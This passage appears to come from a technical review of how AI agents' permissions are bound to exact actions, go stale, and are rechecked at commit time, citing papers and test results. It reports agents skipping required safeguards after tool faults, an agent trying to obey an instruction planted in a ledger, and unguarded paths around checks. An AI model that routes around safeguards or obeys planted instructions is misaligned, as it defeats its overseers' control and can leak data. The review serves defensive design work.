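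That lock sits in one computer's memory, and the protected effect is a test event inside the same program. The trials therefore show that the rules can run as written, but not that a company could keep the same guarantee across its own servers and a bank's. The same team wrote the specification, the program and the expected answers. A second program rechecked the decisions and exposed one disagreement during development, over which reason to report for an empty destination. But both programs use the same code to produce the fingerprints, so an error in that code could pass both. The tests cover one kind of action and do not examine whether an agent could reach the money some other way.

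### Approvals that never covered the action

EBL-Core's fingerprint addresses a failure that does not depend on timing. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reviewed 17 security advisories for three agent products, all for faults the vendors have since fixed. In each case, the product had an approval or a similar permission and then produced a lasting effect outside the scope of that permission. In five cases, the approval remained in force after something it depended on had changed, such as a file, a setting or a policy. In the other twelve, nothing the approval depended on had changed, but the product did something the approval had never covered, for example by acting in a different place or with details the user had not approved.

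Rechecking the facts would not have helped in those twelve cases, because no facts had changed since approval. Those cases needed a binding, a link between the approval and the exact action it covers. Consistent with this, the vendors classed four of the five cases where facts had changed as time-of-check to time-of-use flaws, and none of the twelve.

The review shows that both kinds of failure have occurred in real products, and that a system designed only to catch stale approvals would miss one kind. Its counts can't serve as a failure rate, because 13 of the 17 advisories concern a single product and Santos-Grueiro decided alone which condition each one broke. The selection rules also excluded forged approvals, actions taken with no approval, and four ambiguous cases.

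Widely used software for building agents differs in how it matches a user's approval to the action that runs. According to Santos-Grueiro, LangChain's approval feature matches approvals to waiting calls by their position in a list, and OpenHands runs every waiting action once the user confirms. Neither rereads the approval policy or any outside state when the tool runs. OpenAI's Agents SDK looks up the decision using the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments, which ties the approval more closely to the call that runs.

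Santos-Grueiro also measured the effect of binding a grant to a specific action. In three test services, a grant that recorded only an approval's version number could be used for a different action, despite the services' other protections. After a change of about 30 lines put the whole action into the signed grant, the services rejected all six attempts to misuse one.

A binding covers only the details somebody chose to record. If the standard form of a command omits the folder it runs in, the same command run in another folder has the same fingerprint and passes the check. EBL-Core requires the designer to include every field that can affect the result, but acknowledges that no format can guarantee this. The list of fields is short and well known for payments, but much harder to complete for a shell command, whose result can depend on almost anything on the machine.

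### When one path avoids the check

If the agent also has an unguarded command line that can reach the bank, it can pay without a grant. Every test in the table above would still pass, since none of them involves the command line.

EBL-Core treats complete mediation as a property of the installation. The specification can require a valid grant for redemption, but only the company can ensure that every route to the money goes through redemption. EBL-Core's central proposition, that each protected effect traces back to an ALLOW decision for that exact action, holds only if the company has done this.

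An unguarded path matters more when someone is attacking. An attacker who can influence the agent will steer it to that path, so guarding 99 paths out of 100 may achieve very little. Partial coverage helps more when a permission has lapsed and nobody is attacking, because an agent that normally pays through the payment tool will usually trigger the check there. If the check refuses the payment, though, the agent may look for another way to finish its task.

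According to Das, a component counts as the final check only if skipping it makes the effect impossible. Each route to the same effect, whether a web request, a browser, a shell or another agent, must either enforce the check or be unable to produce the effect. For the supplier payment, the company would have to list everything that can instruct the bank, including old scripts, administrators' consoles and browsers that staff have left logged in. Compiling that list is likely to take more work than the checking software.

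### Two ways to close the other paths

Faramesh and the Sovereign Assurance Boundary both put a check between agents and the systems they act on, but they make it unavoidable in different ways. Fatmi, who works at the company developing Faramesh, describes its boundary as "non-bypassable". The control software signs an authorization for each permitted action, and the component that carries out the action must refuse anything without a matching authorization. The paper assumes that these components obey the boundary's decisions. If a payment service accepts requests without checking for the authorization, Faramesh cannot stop them. The boundary is therefore non-bypassable only if it is installed correctly, which each company has to confirm for itself.

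Fatmi tested the design on one computer, with a component built to demand the authorization. None of the 10,000 direct calls or 50,000 attempts under an outdated policy succeeded. The paper also reports "coverage", defined as one minus the share of execution attempts in which an action ran without a valid authorization. Coverage was 0.9987 with deliberate bypass attempts and 0.9993 without them. By this definition, the first figure means that about 13 in every 10,000 attempts ran without a valid authorization, which is hard to reconcile with the report that no direct calls or outdated-policy attempts succeeded. Fatmi attributes the gap to probes and faults that the test itself injected. The figure may also count refused attempts, although the stated formula doesn't.

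*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) relies on credentials instead. Its agents hold no standing credentials and can only propose changes. A separate program, the broker, has the authority to make changes, and the cloud services accept them only from it. An agent that reaches a cloud service through a command line therefore has nothing to log in with. This still assumes that agents have no access to credentials, but a company can check that by finding out who holds which keys. The developers Salomon and colleagues described would have failed this check, because their agents' working environments contained credentials for production databases.

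In this design, an approved change receives a signed certificate, and the broker rechecks the certificate immediately before acting. It checks the signature, the exact change, the validity period, the policy version and whether anyone has revoked the permission. It also compares the live system with the evidence behind the approval. For example, suppose an agent gets approval to open a network port during an outage. If the firewall's settings drift beyond a set margin before the change takes effect, the broker refuses to open the port. The margin allows for harmless drift, which would force a new decision under EBL-Core's exact match, but someone has to decide how much drift is harmless. When the broker cannot get current revocation information, it refuses the riskier kinds of action.

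He and Yu, who developed the design at OpenKedge.io, ran 500 sample changes five times each on a single workstation with simulated cloud services. The broker took a median of 0.15 milliseconds to check the signature and revocation status, compared with 185 milliseconds for the review by several automated validators that some changes need before approval. This late check therefore adds very little delay, although reading the live state of a real cloud service would take longer. The system wrongly admitted unsafe changes at a rate of 0.4%. Those changes passed through the boundary with valid certificates, so closing every other path would not have stopped them.

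Concentrating the credentials also makes the broker and its signing keys an attractive target, and He and Yu accept that an attacker who takes over these components defeats every guarantee. They name emergency access as another risk. During an outage, staff may need to act faster than the normal checks allow, but a bypass built for emergencies is also there the rest of the time. He and Yu propose sending emergency changes through the same broker, with narrow permissions that expire quickly and a mandatory review afterwards. This keeps a single path, but it fails if the broker itself has broken down.

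## Which changes in context, data or task make a permission stale

A check at the execution boundary can catch a stale permission only if someone has already decided which changes make it stale. EBL-Core requires an exact match, so any recorded change invalidates the permission, while approval for a whole session remains valid until the user logs out, whatever else changes. Between these extremes, the principal has to specify which changes matter, and Zhang and Zhang want this specified in the grant.

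### The transition envelope

Each grant in their scheme carries a transition envelope, a list of the kinds of change that the grant may survive. For a coding agent, the list might include edits to the application and revisions of the plan but not the addition of a tool. The monitor gives each change it observes a label for its kind. Write M for the envelope and λ₁, λ₂, …, λ_t for the labels recorded since the principal issued the grant. The grant survives only if

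λ_i ∈ M for every i ≤ t

One label outside M suspends the grant before the next protected action. The condition covers the whole history, so undoing a change does not restore the grant. If the agent loads an unlisted tool and removes it an hour later, the label stays in the record. This is strict but reasonable, since the tool may have left behind something like an entry in the agent's memory.

The envelope stays fixed during the run even as active authority expands and contracts. If the envelope shrank with the active authority, a change the monitor accepted at ten o'clock could become a violation at eleven just because the agent had given up authority it no longer needed.

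The effect ceiling limits what the agent may do under a grant, whereas the transition envelope determines whether there is still a grant to act under. The two checks are independent, so there are four combinations:

| | Proposed authority is within the ceiling | Proposed authority exceeds the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Every change is in the envelope | The grant continues | The monitor cuts the proposal back to the ceiling and the grant continues |
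| Some change is outside the envelope | The monitor suspends the grant | The monitor suspends the grant |

Zhang and Zhang care most about the bottom left cell. Suppose a company lets an agent pay invoices up to $50,000, and its IT department then moves the agent to another provider's model. The agent asks to pay the same invoice as before, well under the limit. But the company assessed a different model when it issued the grant, and if the envelope does not list a change of provider, the payment has to wait for a person.

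### Six kinds of change

Zhang and Zhang sort the changes that can make a grant stale into six classes:

| Class | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Control state: the model, instructions, skills and memory that select actions | The provider replaces the model | Assess the agent again; continue if the envelope lists such a replacement, otherwise suspend |
| Capability: tools, services, credentials, file access | The test runner starts reporting to a remote server | Work out again which effects are possible; narrow the active authority or ask for a new grant |
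| Delegation | The agent starts a second agent to write release notes | Continue, giving the second agent only what that subtask needs |
| Task or phase | The agent moves from drafting an email to sending it | Hold the new effect back until the conditions for the new phase are met |
| Trust context: outside content that comes to steer the agent | Text from a web page enters the agent's permanent memory | Record its origin; continue with low-impact work and ask for a review before high-impact effects |
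| Enforcement: the controls themselves | Someone loosens the approval policy or switches off the log | Suspend until a person with authority outside the agent's reach has approved the change |

The classes of change overlap. For example, a web page that becomes a standing instruction changes both the trust context and the control state. Zhang and Zhang present the classes as a checklist for monitoring and let the terms of each grant determine the response.

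For the trust context, the need for a recheck depends on whether the text persists. Reading a supplier's web page to answer one question may not by itself require one. But if the agent saves "this supplier's invoices need no purchase order" from the page as a rule, that text can influence every later payment.

Comparing an agent's earlier and later tool lists is a common but rough way to detect changes in capability. The remote service behind a tool can change while the tool's name and local wrapper stay the same, and a new version of a tool may have exactly the same effects as the old one.

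Changes to enforcement are the most serious because the non-amplification theorem assumes that the agent cannot modify the monitor. An agent with permission to edit a repository may also be able to edit the file that sets which edits need review, in which case the ceiling no longer guarantees anything.

### From testing to deployment

In the hardest case, a permission becomes stale even though nothing about the agent changes. A coding agent edits a program and runs its tests on a local machine. The tests pass, and the next step is to push the changes to a shared repository from which the company deploys its software. The agent's model, instructions, memory and tools are the same as during testing, so a monitor that watches only the agent detects no change.

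The task now requires a different set of effects. Zhang and Zhang define the need at a given step as the family of all effect sets large enough to permit at least one complete plan. During testing, local file edits and test runs are enough. For the push, every complete plan includes an update to a remote branch, so every sufficient set must contain that update. The potential harm is also greater, because a bad deployment may reach customers within minutes, while a failed local test harms nobody.

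If the grant covered only editing and testing, a push does not involve a stale permission, because the grant never covered it and an ordinary check of the requested effect would refuse it. But a company that wants the fix shipped will often issue one grant for the whole job, with the remote update below its ceiling. If everything below the ceiling is active from the start, the monitor will permit a push at any moment, even before the agent has run a single test. Tying the remote update to the deployment phase prevents this, because the update stays outside the active authority until the task has met the conditions for entering that phase.

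The monitor then has to learn the task's phase from a source the agent cannot control, because a compromised agent could falsely announce that testing is over. The request to push is a better signal, since the monitor has to classify that effect anyway. The condition for entering a phase matters just as much, and a reviewer's signature is better than a passing test that the agent could have edited.

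A model upgrade can change the agent while the required and reachable effects stay the same. Whether the grant should lapse depends on what the principal was relying on. Under the same $50,000 ceiling, one model may question a duplicate invoice that another would pay, and no list of permitted effects shows the difference. But if every minor update suspends every grant, staff will soon renew grants without reading them. Zhang and Zhang consider bitwise identity too strict and session identity too weak, and have no general solution in between. A company could list in the envelope a class of upgrades that do not suspend the grant, such as model versions that have passed its own tests on past invoices.

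### Changed records and evidence that no longer applies

Many permissions go stale because data changes, even when the agent and task stay the same. The simplest case is a changed record. For a payment, checking only the fields it depends on avoids false alarms when someone edits other fields.

Evidence can also expire. If company policy accepts a fraud clearance for 24 hours, a payment released after that needs a new one. The software can usually fetch it and continue without asking anybody.

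It is easier to overlook evidence that is still in date but no longer fits the circumstances. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, requires both properties before an item of evidence e counts at time t:

Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, X_t)

X_t stands for the current state of the agent and its surroundings. In the paper's main example, a firm has evaluated a trading agent in markets below a certain volatility and lets it trade on its own. A severe disruption then pushes volatility above that level. The evaluation report is still genuine and unexpired, and the agent has not changed, but the report contains no evidence about the current market conditions. Shajari's system can then narrow the agent's authority, for instance by limiting it to smaller positions, trades that a person approves, or recommendations. If the market calms down and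 the evidence applies again, the system can restore the authority, up to the ceiling.

### What the agent has already read

An agent's authority may also need to shrink because of what it has learned during the task. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* describes a design for this from Cloudflare, a network and security company. Its Trust Ratchet withdraws authority when the agent is about to receive protected data.

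His example is a finance agent that runs every night. It fetches a settlement report from a payment processor, compares it with two of the company's ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team's channel. It is also initially allowed to open a support case with the processor for defined exceptions. When the report arrives, the company's policy classifies it as protected, so the surrounding software holds it back from the model. The software withdraws the agent's access to the processor and its support desk, and releases the report to the model only after every enforcement point has confirmed the new restrictions.

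One of the ledgers contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to comply, but the software blocks it, even though the original grant covered support cases. The agent can still post its summary, which has a status and some totals but no free-text field.

Not even a person can restore the withdrawn authority during the task. Work that needs it has to start as a new task, and if protected data is carried into that task, the restrictions normally apply there too. Silverlock admits that broad restrictions will also block harmless work, and that data could still leak through an approved destination that an attacker controls. He presents a reference architecture but reports no tests of it.

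Reclassification is harder to handle after the agent has read the material. If the legal department marks a contract as confidential halfway through a task, the text is already in the model's input and it is too late to withhold it. The software can still close the outgoing channels if the policy lists reclassification as a trigger and the new label reaches the software in time.

### Retries and detours after a failure

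When a tool fails, an agent often retries or looks for another way to finish the task, and the new method may leave out a protection that the old one included. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with seven models on twelve tasks that involved editing files, uploading them or querying databases. Each task required a safeguard, such as scanning a report for sensitive information before uploading it, and the researchers made some of these safeguards fail temporarily.

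Agents went on to act without the required protection after the fault in 41 of 249 runs with faults aimed at the safeguards, compared with 9 of 247 runs with random faults. In 39 of these 50 runs, the agent still completed its task, so a company that checked only the results would have missed the problem. Agents also skipped safeguards in about a third of the runs without faults. Five of the seven model series date from 2024 or 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

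An attacker can exploit this without giving the agent any instructions. If two applications share a quota for the scanning service, someone who controls one of them can use up the quota. The other application's scan then fails while its upload tool still works.

Ma and colleagues attach the requirement to the effect instead of to the sequence of steps. An upload needs a scan of the file's current contents and a valid authorization, whichever tools the agent uses. If the authorization succeeds but the scan then fails, the agent still needs a successful scan but not a new authorization. If the agent edits the file after the scan, the old scan no longer counts. Order can also matter, since a backup made after an edit doesn't preserve the original file.

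A retry can also differ slightly from the approved action. In one of the researchers' payment cases, the fee rose from 20 to 21 after approval. The new fee was within the permitted limit, but the software required a new approval because the old one covered only a fee of 20. This takes little effort if software can issue the new approval, though it seems harsh for a difference of one unit.

In a separate scripted test, the researchers let an authorization lapse between planning and execution, for example through revocation, expiry or a change of policy. Software that relied on the authorization from the start of the session rejected none of the 112 outdated operations. Software that reread the authorization before each operation rejected all 112 and allowed all 16 legitimate recoveries, where the authorization was still valid. No model chose the steps, so the test shows that the recheck works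 when software performs it, but not how agents would behave around it.

### Authorization decay

A permission can also go stale through a series of small changes, none of which would justify a recheck on its own. For example, the employee who set up an agent moves to another department, a supplier's contract runs out, and the company revises its spending rules, but the stored permission stays the same. This can be called authorization decay. It differs from Zhang and Zhang's rule of deliberately withdrawing authority an agent has not used for a while, because in authorization decay the authority stays in force after the reasons for it have disappeared.

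*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and permissions over long periods, found only a few recent works that deal with permission directly. These works offer ways to grant and check permissions, but almost none to revoke them dynamically or let them age. The survey also found almost no way to audit whether the authority behind an action was current when the agent acted.

Expiry dates help, but setting one means guessing when the facts will change. Muro's supplier came under fraud review three minutes after approval, when a one-hour permission would have had 57 minutes left. A two-minute permission would have expired before the queued payment was due, even if nothing was wrong.

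For agents that run on a schedule, *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates the owner's long-term authorization from the permission to act. If the owner authorizes a nightly reconciliation, for example, the system can create a short-lived permission for each night's run under the latest company policy. A rule that changes on Tuesday afternoon therefore applies that night, and nobody has to track down old permissions. The method does not help with changes that happen during a run.

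### Authority epochs and basis versions

If an action waits in a queue, the software at the execution boundary needs a quick way to check whether anything relevant has changed since the action was authorized. Shajari does this with two counters that record different kinds of change.

The authority epoch is a version number for the agent's active authority, which Shajari calls effective authority. Suppose a trading agent receives authorization for an order under epoch 41 and the order enters a queue. New evidence then leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit, and the epoch advances to 42. When the order reaches the execution boundary, the software rejects it because its authorization is from epoch 41. The order can go ahead only after a complete new authorization under epoch 42. The unchanged trading policy produced a smaller limit from new evidence, so a system that reacted only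 to policy edits would have let the order through.

The basis version tracks changes to the facts behind a particular authorization that don't affect the agent's general authority. Suppose the agent may place orders of up to $10,000, and the compliance team has given an $8,000 order the clearance it needs. The team then withdraws the clearance while the order is waiting. The epoch stays at 41 because the agent may still place orders of up to $10,000. But the basis version advances, and the order's authorization fails because it carries the old basis version.

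The rule for the two counters is:

- If the active authority changes, the epoch advances.
- If the active authority stays the same but authorizations already issued need a new check, only the basis version advances.
- If neither applies, both numbers stay as they are.

If an agent had a single counter, withdrawing clearance for one order would make all of that agent's waiting orders look stale. A basis version shared by many orders would cause the same problem, so a company would need to decide which facts each version covers. Shajari's trading prototype rejects orders from an old epoch before they reach a simulated broker, but it does not yet enforce basis versions.

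### Five changes to the supplier payment

Muro's $42,000 payment has been approved and is waiting in the queue. In this example, the grant has the premises listed earlier, the agent's limit is $50,000 per payment, and the transition envelope permits only model versions the company has tested.

| Change while the payment waits | Decision |
|---|---|
| Staff correct the supplier's telephone number | Continue |
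| The provider moves the agent to a model version the company has not tested | Suspend and ask the finance manager |
| The company lowers the agent's limit to $40,000 | Refuse and ask for a new grant |
| The fraud team opens a review and closes it an hour later, clearing the supplier | Decide again, then pay if the conditions hold |
| The fraud-status service fails, and the agent offers this morning's "clear" result instead | Hold until a current source answers |

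The telephone number is easy because no premise mentions it.

The envelope as written requires suspending the payment because the new model is untested, but this achieves little here. The account and amount are already fixed, and the new model has no further choice to make about this payment. A better envelope would let a queued payment remain authorized after a model change and suspend only the agent's authority to prepare new ones.

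Lowering the limit starts a new epoch. The $42,000 payment now exceeds the agent's authority, so it needs approval from somebody with a higher limit. A $30,000 payment in the same queue would also fail at first, because its authorization carries the old epoch, but would pass when the software rechecked it.

The payment would stop if the fraud review were still open. Once the review closes, a check that reads only the current status returns "clear" and allows the payment. A basis version would have advanced when the review opened, so the payment would need a new decision. That decision is worthwhile because a review can end with conditions, such as paying only into an account that the fraud team has verified.

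When the status service fails, the agent may be tempted to take the kind of detour that Ma and colleagues studied. The morning's result is genuine, but it does not show the supplier's current status. Another source with current information would work as well as the usual service, and the agent should be free to look for one.

### The cost of rechecking

An agent's surroundings change constantly, so an agent that stopped for every change would never finish anything, and nobody quoted here proposes that rule. Shajari's system records which evidence, claims and permissions depend on which facts. When a fact changes, the software follows these links and re-evaluates only what they lead to. A link shows only that a change might matter, so the re-evaluation often leaves everything as it was. For instance, a fall in a trading account's balance may make an order impossible to carry out without changing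 whether the agent is authorised to place it.

A recheck by software also disrupts work much less than refusing an action or asking a person to approve it. The late check in He and Yu's tests added almost no delay. Silverlock points to Windows User Account Control, which asked people to confirm so many harmless actions that they clicked through without reading. He would keep human approval for new kinds of task and a few high-risk actions.

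Ma and colleagues measured how much refusals reduce task completion. Across 864 runs, all 97 cases of lost protection occurred without enforcement, as expected if the gate is installed correctly. When safeguards failed and the software only blocked the unsafe action, agents using GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks. They completed 21 of 33 when the software also explained what was missing and guided them towards a permitted route. With the same help, DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35, but other models gained little. So a good part of the lost work came from leaving the agent without a way forward after the refusal.

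The objection still has some force, because nobody knows how often harmless changes would suspend a grant in ordinary use. Zhang and Zhang propose measuring this rate but have not yet done so. Selective rechecking also depends on a complete record of the links between facts and permissions, and Shajari regards detecting missing links as an open research problem.

### Who has to observe the change

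These rules have no effect until the monitor receives notice of the change. The agent is an unreliable source, since a compromised agent can fail to report a change and an honest one may never detect it. The notice has to come from whoever controls the thing that changed, such as the software that loads the agent's tools, the team that owns the supplier record, or the administrator who edits the policy.

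The monitor can detect a change by receiving a notice when it happens or by rereading the facts just before the action. Rereading is enough for a premise such as the fraud status, and it works even if a notice was lost. It cannot detect a change that has already been reversed, such as a tool that was loaded and then removed, unless a record of it exists. A transition envelope relies on history, so it needs notices or a log that the agent cannot edit.

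If a system has several enforcement points, each has to receive notice of the change. In Silverlock's design, the protected data stays blocked until all of them confirm it, so a single broken component can halt the task. Without that rule, the channel to the support desk in his example might stay open for a few seconds after the report had reached the model, long enough for an agent to send the report.

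Model changes are the hardest to observe because a provider can alter a model without changing its name. A company whose grants depend on the model would need the provider to announce every change, or would have to test the model regularly itself and treat an unexpected difference in the results as a change of model.

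## Checking authority at the moment an action takes effect

Software that rereads a supplier's record just before a payment can still miss a change. Suppose it finds no fraud review at two o'clock and sends the transfer a fifth of a second later. If the fraud team opens a review in between, the money goes to a supplier under review. Checking later shortens this interval, but something can still change as long as checking and paying are separate steps.

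Santos-Grueiro proposes a rule called commit-time authorization in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (July 2026, revised November 2026). To commit a change is to make it lasting, as when a database saves a record. The rule requires at least one complete and current justification to cover the exact effect at the moment of commit.

### The five parts of a justification

A justification can have up to five parts. The right-hand column applies them to Muro's payment:

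| Part | What must hold at the moment of commit | For the supplier payment |
|---|---|---|
| Live grant | The permission has not expired and nobody has withdrawn it | The finance manager's approval still stands |
| Current premises | The outside facts behind the grant still hold | No fraud review; purchase order unchanged |
| Finished dependencies | The steps the effect relies on are complete | The invoice match has finished |
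| Exact binding | The grant covers this very effect | Same account, amount and invoice |
| Eligible path | The run that makes the request may still act | Nobody has cancelled the run |

Every policy must require a grant and a binding, and whoever writes the policy decides which other parts the effect needs. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, publishing code to a repository also needed a premise about the repository's state.

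In slightly simplified notation, write σ for the state of the world at the moment of commit, c for the exact effect and J for one candidate justification. J is a bundle of claims, such as "approval 3 is live", each signed by the service that knows the fact. If the policy requires all five parts, then

Valid(σ, c, J) ⇔ Whole(J) ∧ Live(J) ∧ Current(J) ∧ Ready(J) ∧ Binds(J, c) ∧ Eligible(J)

The last five terms are the rows of the table, evaluated in state σ. Whole(J) means that the claims are authentic and all belong to the same candidate. The software may hold several candidates, which form a set 𝒞, and the effect is authorized if at least one of them is valid:

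Authorized(σ, c, 𝒞) ⇔ ∃ J ∈ 𝒞 : Valid(σ, c, J)

A second manager's approval can therefore save a payment after the first manager withdraws, provided the second approval is complete on its own.

### Two approvals that do not add up to one

Santos-Grueiro shows what goes wrong without the term Whole(J), using the example of a ticket whose version number rises when someone edits it. Approval 3 was given at version 7 and is still live. Approval 4 was given at version 8, the current version, and has since been revoked. An agent now tries to change the ticket.

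It has no authority to do so. The one approval that still stands concerns version 7, and the edit that produced version 8 might have changed that approver's mind. The only approval of version 8 is gone. But a program that checks each field separately can take the live grant from approval 3 and the version number from approval 4:

| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the grant live? | Yes | No | Yes, from approval 3 |
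| Does the version match? | No | Yes | Yes, from approval 4 |
| Field-by-field check | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |
| One whole justification required | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Every claim in the mixture is true and properly signed. The field-by-field check establishes only that some approval is live and that some approval matches the version:

(∃ J : Live(J)) ∧ (∃ J′ : Current(J′))

Commit-time authorization requires one approval to meet both conditions:

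∃ J : Live(J) ∧ Current(J)

A company could build the faulty check without noticing. For instance, it might run one query for a live approval for the ticket and another for an approval of the current version, and both would return a result.

To prevent mixing, each claim includes its candidate's identifier, and the software rejects any bundle whose identifiers differ. This works only if the approval service issues claims correctly and never reuses an identifier. If the service attached a version 8 premise to approval 3's grant, the software would accept the result as a complete justification.

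The rule can also reject a mixture even when the agent has authority. If approval 4 were live again, the software would still reject the mixture, but it would then check approval 4's own claims and accept them. Santos-Grueiro tested mixing only in constructed cases, so it is unclear whether any deployed product makes this mistake.

### Why a late check still leaves a gap

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of the interval between check and use in agents built on language models. It used 66 realistic tasks and tested rewriting prompts, monitoring resources for changes and fusing tools. Together, the three measures reduced the share of vulnerable runs only from 12% to 8%.

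Santos-Grueiro compared a late recheck, which rereads the resource before the write, with a check inside the service that makes the change. Three small test services, which managed web page accounts, tickets and branches of an agent's work, each received four authorized and four unauthorized requests. The late recheck stopped three of the twelve unauthorized requests. It missed forged claims, which rereading the resource could not expose, and every case in which authority lapsed after the recheck. When the services checked the full justification and wrote the change in one indivisible step, they refused all twelve unauthorized requests and applied all twelve authorized ones.

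A lock is one way to make the check and the write a single indivisible step. The service prevents anyone from changing the approval or the record until it has finished both. If a manager tries to withdraw approval during this time, the withdrawal takes effect only after the write. In one of the tests without a lock, the write happened after the approval had been withdrawn.

A conditional write does the same thing by sending a condition with the change, as in "close this ticket only if it is still at version 8". The service compares the version and writes in one step, so the write fails if another edit came first. Approvals need similar treatment. *Loopjacking* (2026), a paper on attacks that divert a person's approval to a different operation, recommends rebuilding the full operation just before release and comparing it with what the person approved. The software then applies current policy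 and uses up the approval in the same step that carries out the operation.

A conditional write checks only the facts in its condition. On the web, the standard If-Match request header checks that the resource to be changed is still the version the client expects. If the approval is stored in a separate service, withdrawing it doesn't change the ticket's version, so the write still succeeds. A lock inside the ticket service doesn't help either, because it can't prevent changes to the other service's records.

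### Reservations between separate services

When separate services hold approvals and tickets, Santos-Grueiro uses a reservation, a short-lived grant for one use. The approval service checks the justification and issues a reservation containing the exact effect, the ticket's version, the policy version, an expiry time and a random number that identifies this use. The ticket service then checks the reservation, marks it as used and makes the change in one step. It doesn't need to contact the approval service again, so withdrawing the approval in the meantime doesn't affect a reservation already issued.

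The reservation's lifetime limits how long this can last, but the two services' clocks may disagree. Let τ be the lifetime and ε the largest error in either clock. Suppose the approval service issues the reservation at true time t₀. Its clock shows at most t₀ + ε, so the expiry time it writes is at most t₀ + ε + τ. The ticket service uses the reservation at true time t₁, when its own clock shows at least t₁ − ε. It accepts only if its clock has not passed the expiry time, so

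t₁ − ε ≤ t₀ + ε + τ

and therefore

t₁ − t₀ ≤ τ + 2ε

With a lifetime of 30 seconds and clocks accurate to within 1 second, the effect can occur at most 32 seconds after the reservation. The worst case is when the approval service's clock is 1 second fast and the ticket service's clock is 1 second slow.

If a payment worked this way and the fraud team opened its review one second after the reservation, the money could still leave up to 31 seconds later. That may be acceptable for an invoice that sat in a queue for minutes. Where it isn't, Santos-Grueiro says the company needs revocable reservations or a joint commit by both services.

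In 300 runs with separate approval and ticket services, each combination of case and defence gave the same result every time:

| What happened to the approval | No check | If-Match on the ticket | Reread both services, then write | Reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Applied | Applied | Applied | Applied |
| It lapsed before the check | Wrongly applied | Wrongly applied | Refused | Refused |
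| It lapsed after the check | Wrongly applied | Wrongly applied | Wrongly applied | Refused |
| It lapsed, but a fresh one covered the effect | Applied | Applied | Applied | Applied |

The last column is limited evidence because in all of these runs the approval lapsed before the approval service had issued a reservation, so the service could decline to issue one. Santos-Grueiro tested withdrawal after a reservation had been issued only in a scripted case with a simulated clock. The approval service issued a reservation at tick 10, set to expire at tick 12, and the approval was revoked at tick 11. The ticket service still accepted the reservation at tick 12 and refused it at tick 13, as the bound predicts.

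A reservation with a very short lifetime can expire before the request finishes. With sixteen workers sharing one client program, almost no requests finished within 100 milliseconds, because the program took a median of 342 milliseconds to pass a reservation on. Giving each worker its own process reduced that delay to about 21 milliseconds, and more than 95% of requests for different tickets then finished in time. When all sixteen workers tried to change the same ticket, only one succeeded, because its write raised the version number and invalidated the other fifteen reservations, which a longer lifetime would not have prevented.

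### Refusals in LangChain and other software

LangChain does not reread outside state when a tool runs, so it can miss a change made while an agent waits for a person's approval. Santos-Grueiro had five models work on ticket tasks and changed something relevant during the wait. In the 23 runs that reached this change, LangChain on its own applied all 28 pending writes, and all were unauthorized. In matching runs with the commit-time check added, the software refused all 28.

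In a broader set of LangChain tasks, the protected software applied all 62 writes that had a current approval for the exact action and refused the other 69. The protection also worked in OpenHands, where the three models that reliably completed the task published code to production in all 12 normal runs. After the production approval was revoked, they never published there, and in 23 of 24 runs they published to a staging target that had its own approval. When only the repository was checked, they published to production in all 12 revoked cases. In another test, a system that coordinates groups of actions made ten publications, six of them without authority. Adding the check blocked those six and allowed the other four.

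In one LangChain case, the models sent two edits together, both approved when the ticket was at version 7. The first edit moved the ticket to version 8, so the second no longer matched its approval and the protected software refused it, even though there had been no outside change. Whether it should have been refused depends on what the approver meant. If the approver saw both edits and wanted both, one approval for the pair would have avoided the problem.

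Much of this work used the same policy for the checks and the scoring, so a rule missing from that policy would not show up as a failure. The results are good evidence that services can enforce a stated policy at the moment of commit, but they come mainly from synthetic tasks. How agents behaved when their authority changed is a separate question.

### What the check costs

Santos-Grueiro's monitor, CommitGate, took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than a simpler program at admission, the step where software decides whether to let a request proceed. These figures are average differences between median times in several configurations. Both programs applied the same policy and used the same reservations, so the figures exclude most of the time that reservations themselves add.

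The complete path, including admission, issuing the reservation and using it, took a median of about 47 to 57 milliseconds. Running the services on two cloud machines instead of one accounted for 2.4 to 3 milliseconds of that. This delay is negligible for a supplier payment but could matter for an agent that makes thousands of small writes.

Much of the delay probably comes from recording each use permanently, so that a crash cannot make a permission usable again after it has already been used. Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, tested a similar mechanism called BSC-R. Issuing and verifying a permission took a median of 0.087 milliseconds in isolation, but a later test that also used the permanent record took 21.1 milliseconds.

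### What the machine-checked proofs assume

Santos-Grueiro wrote the central claims as theorems in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The main theorem states that every effect committed during a whole sequence of events had a valid justification at the moment of commit, even if people revoke grants, edit records or cancel runs between commits.

The theorem assumes complete mediation, meaning that no write can bypass the check, and that each check and its write form one indivisible step. The conclusion that effects were authorized in the principal's sense also requires a sound policy, meaning one that only authorized effects satisfy. The result about approvals 3 and 4 requires honest issuers, unique identifiers and unforgeable signatures. The bound on reservations requires the limit on clock error.

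Santos-Grueiro also proved 20 counterexamples that show where the guarantees no longer hold. For example, an effect can occur without a valid justification if a service applies a decision it made before a revocation, or if a program writes directly to the database. An incomplete policy permits a forbidden effect even when the service checks and writes in one step.

The proofs concern a mathematical model, and Lean did not verify that the Python services match it. The model omits crash recovery and policy changes, and it assumes that a record never returns to an earlier version number. The prototypes with separate services also do not meet the honest-issuance condition. In the 300 runs, the reservation referred to the ticket version that the agent had observed. The test kept this version equal to the approved one, but the prototype itself did not guarantee that the two would match.

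### When nobody revokes the permission

A system that honours every cancellation can still carry out an outdated action. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, using the approval software in DSH, a research prototype of an agent system. One session read a file and queued a change to it for approval. A second session then got approval for its own change and saved a newer version. When the first session's change was approved, the software checked the user, file path, operation type and permission version, found them all in order, and overwrote the newer file.

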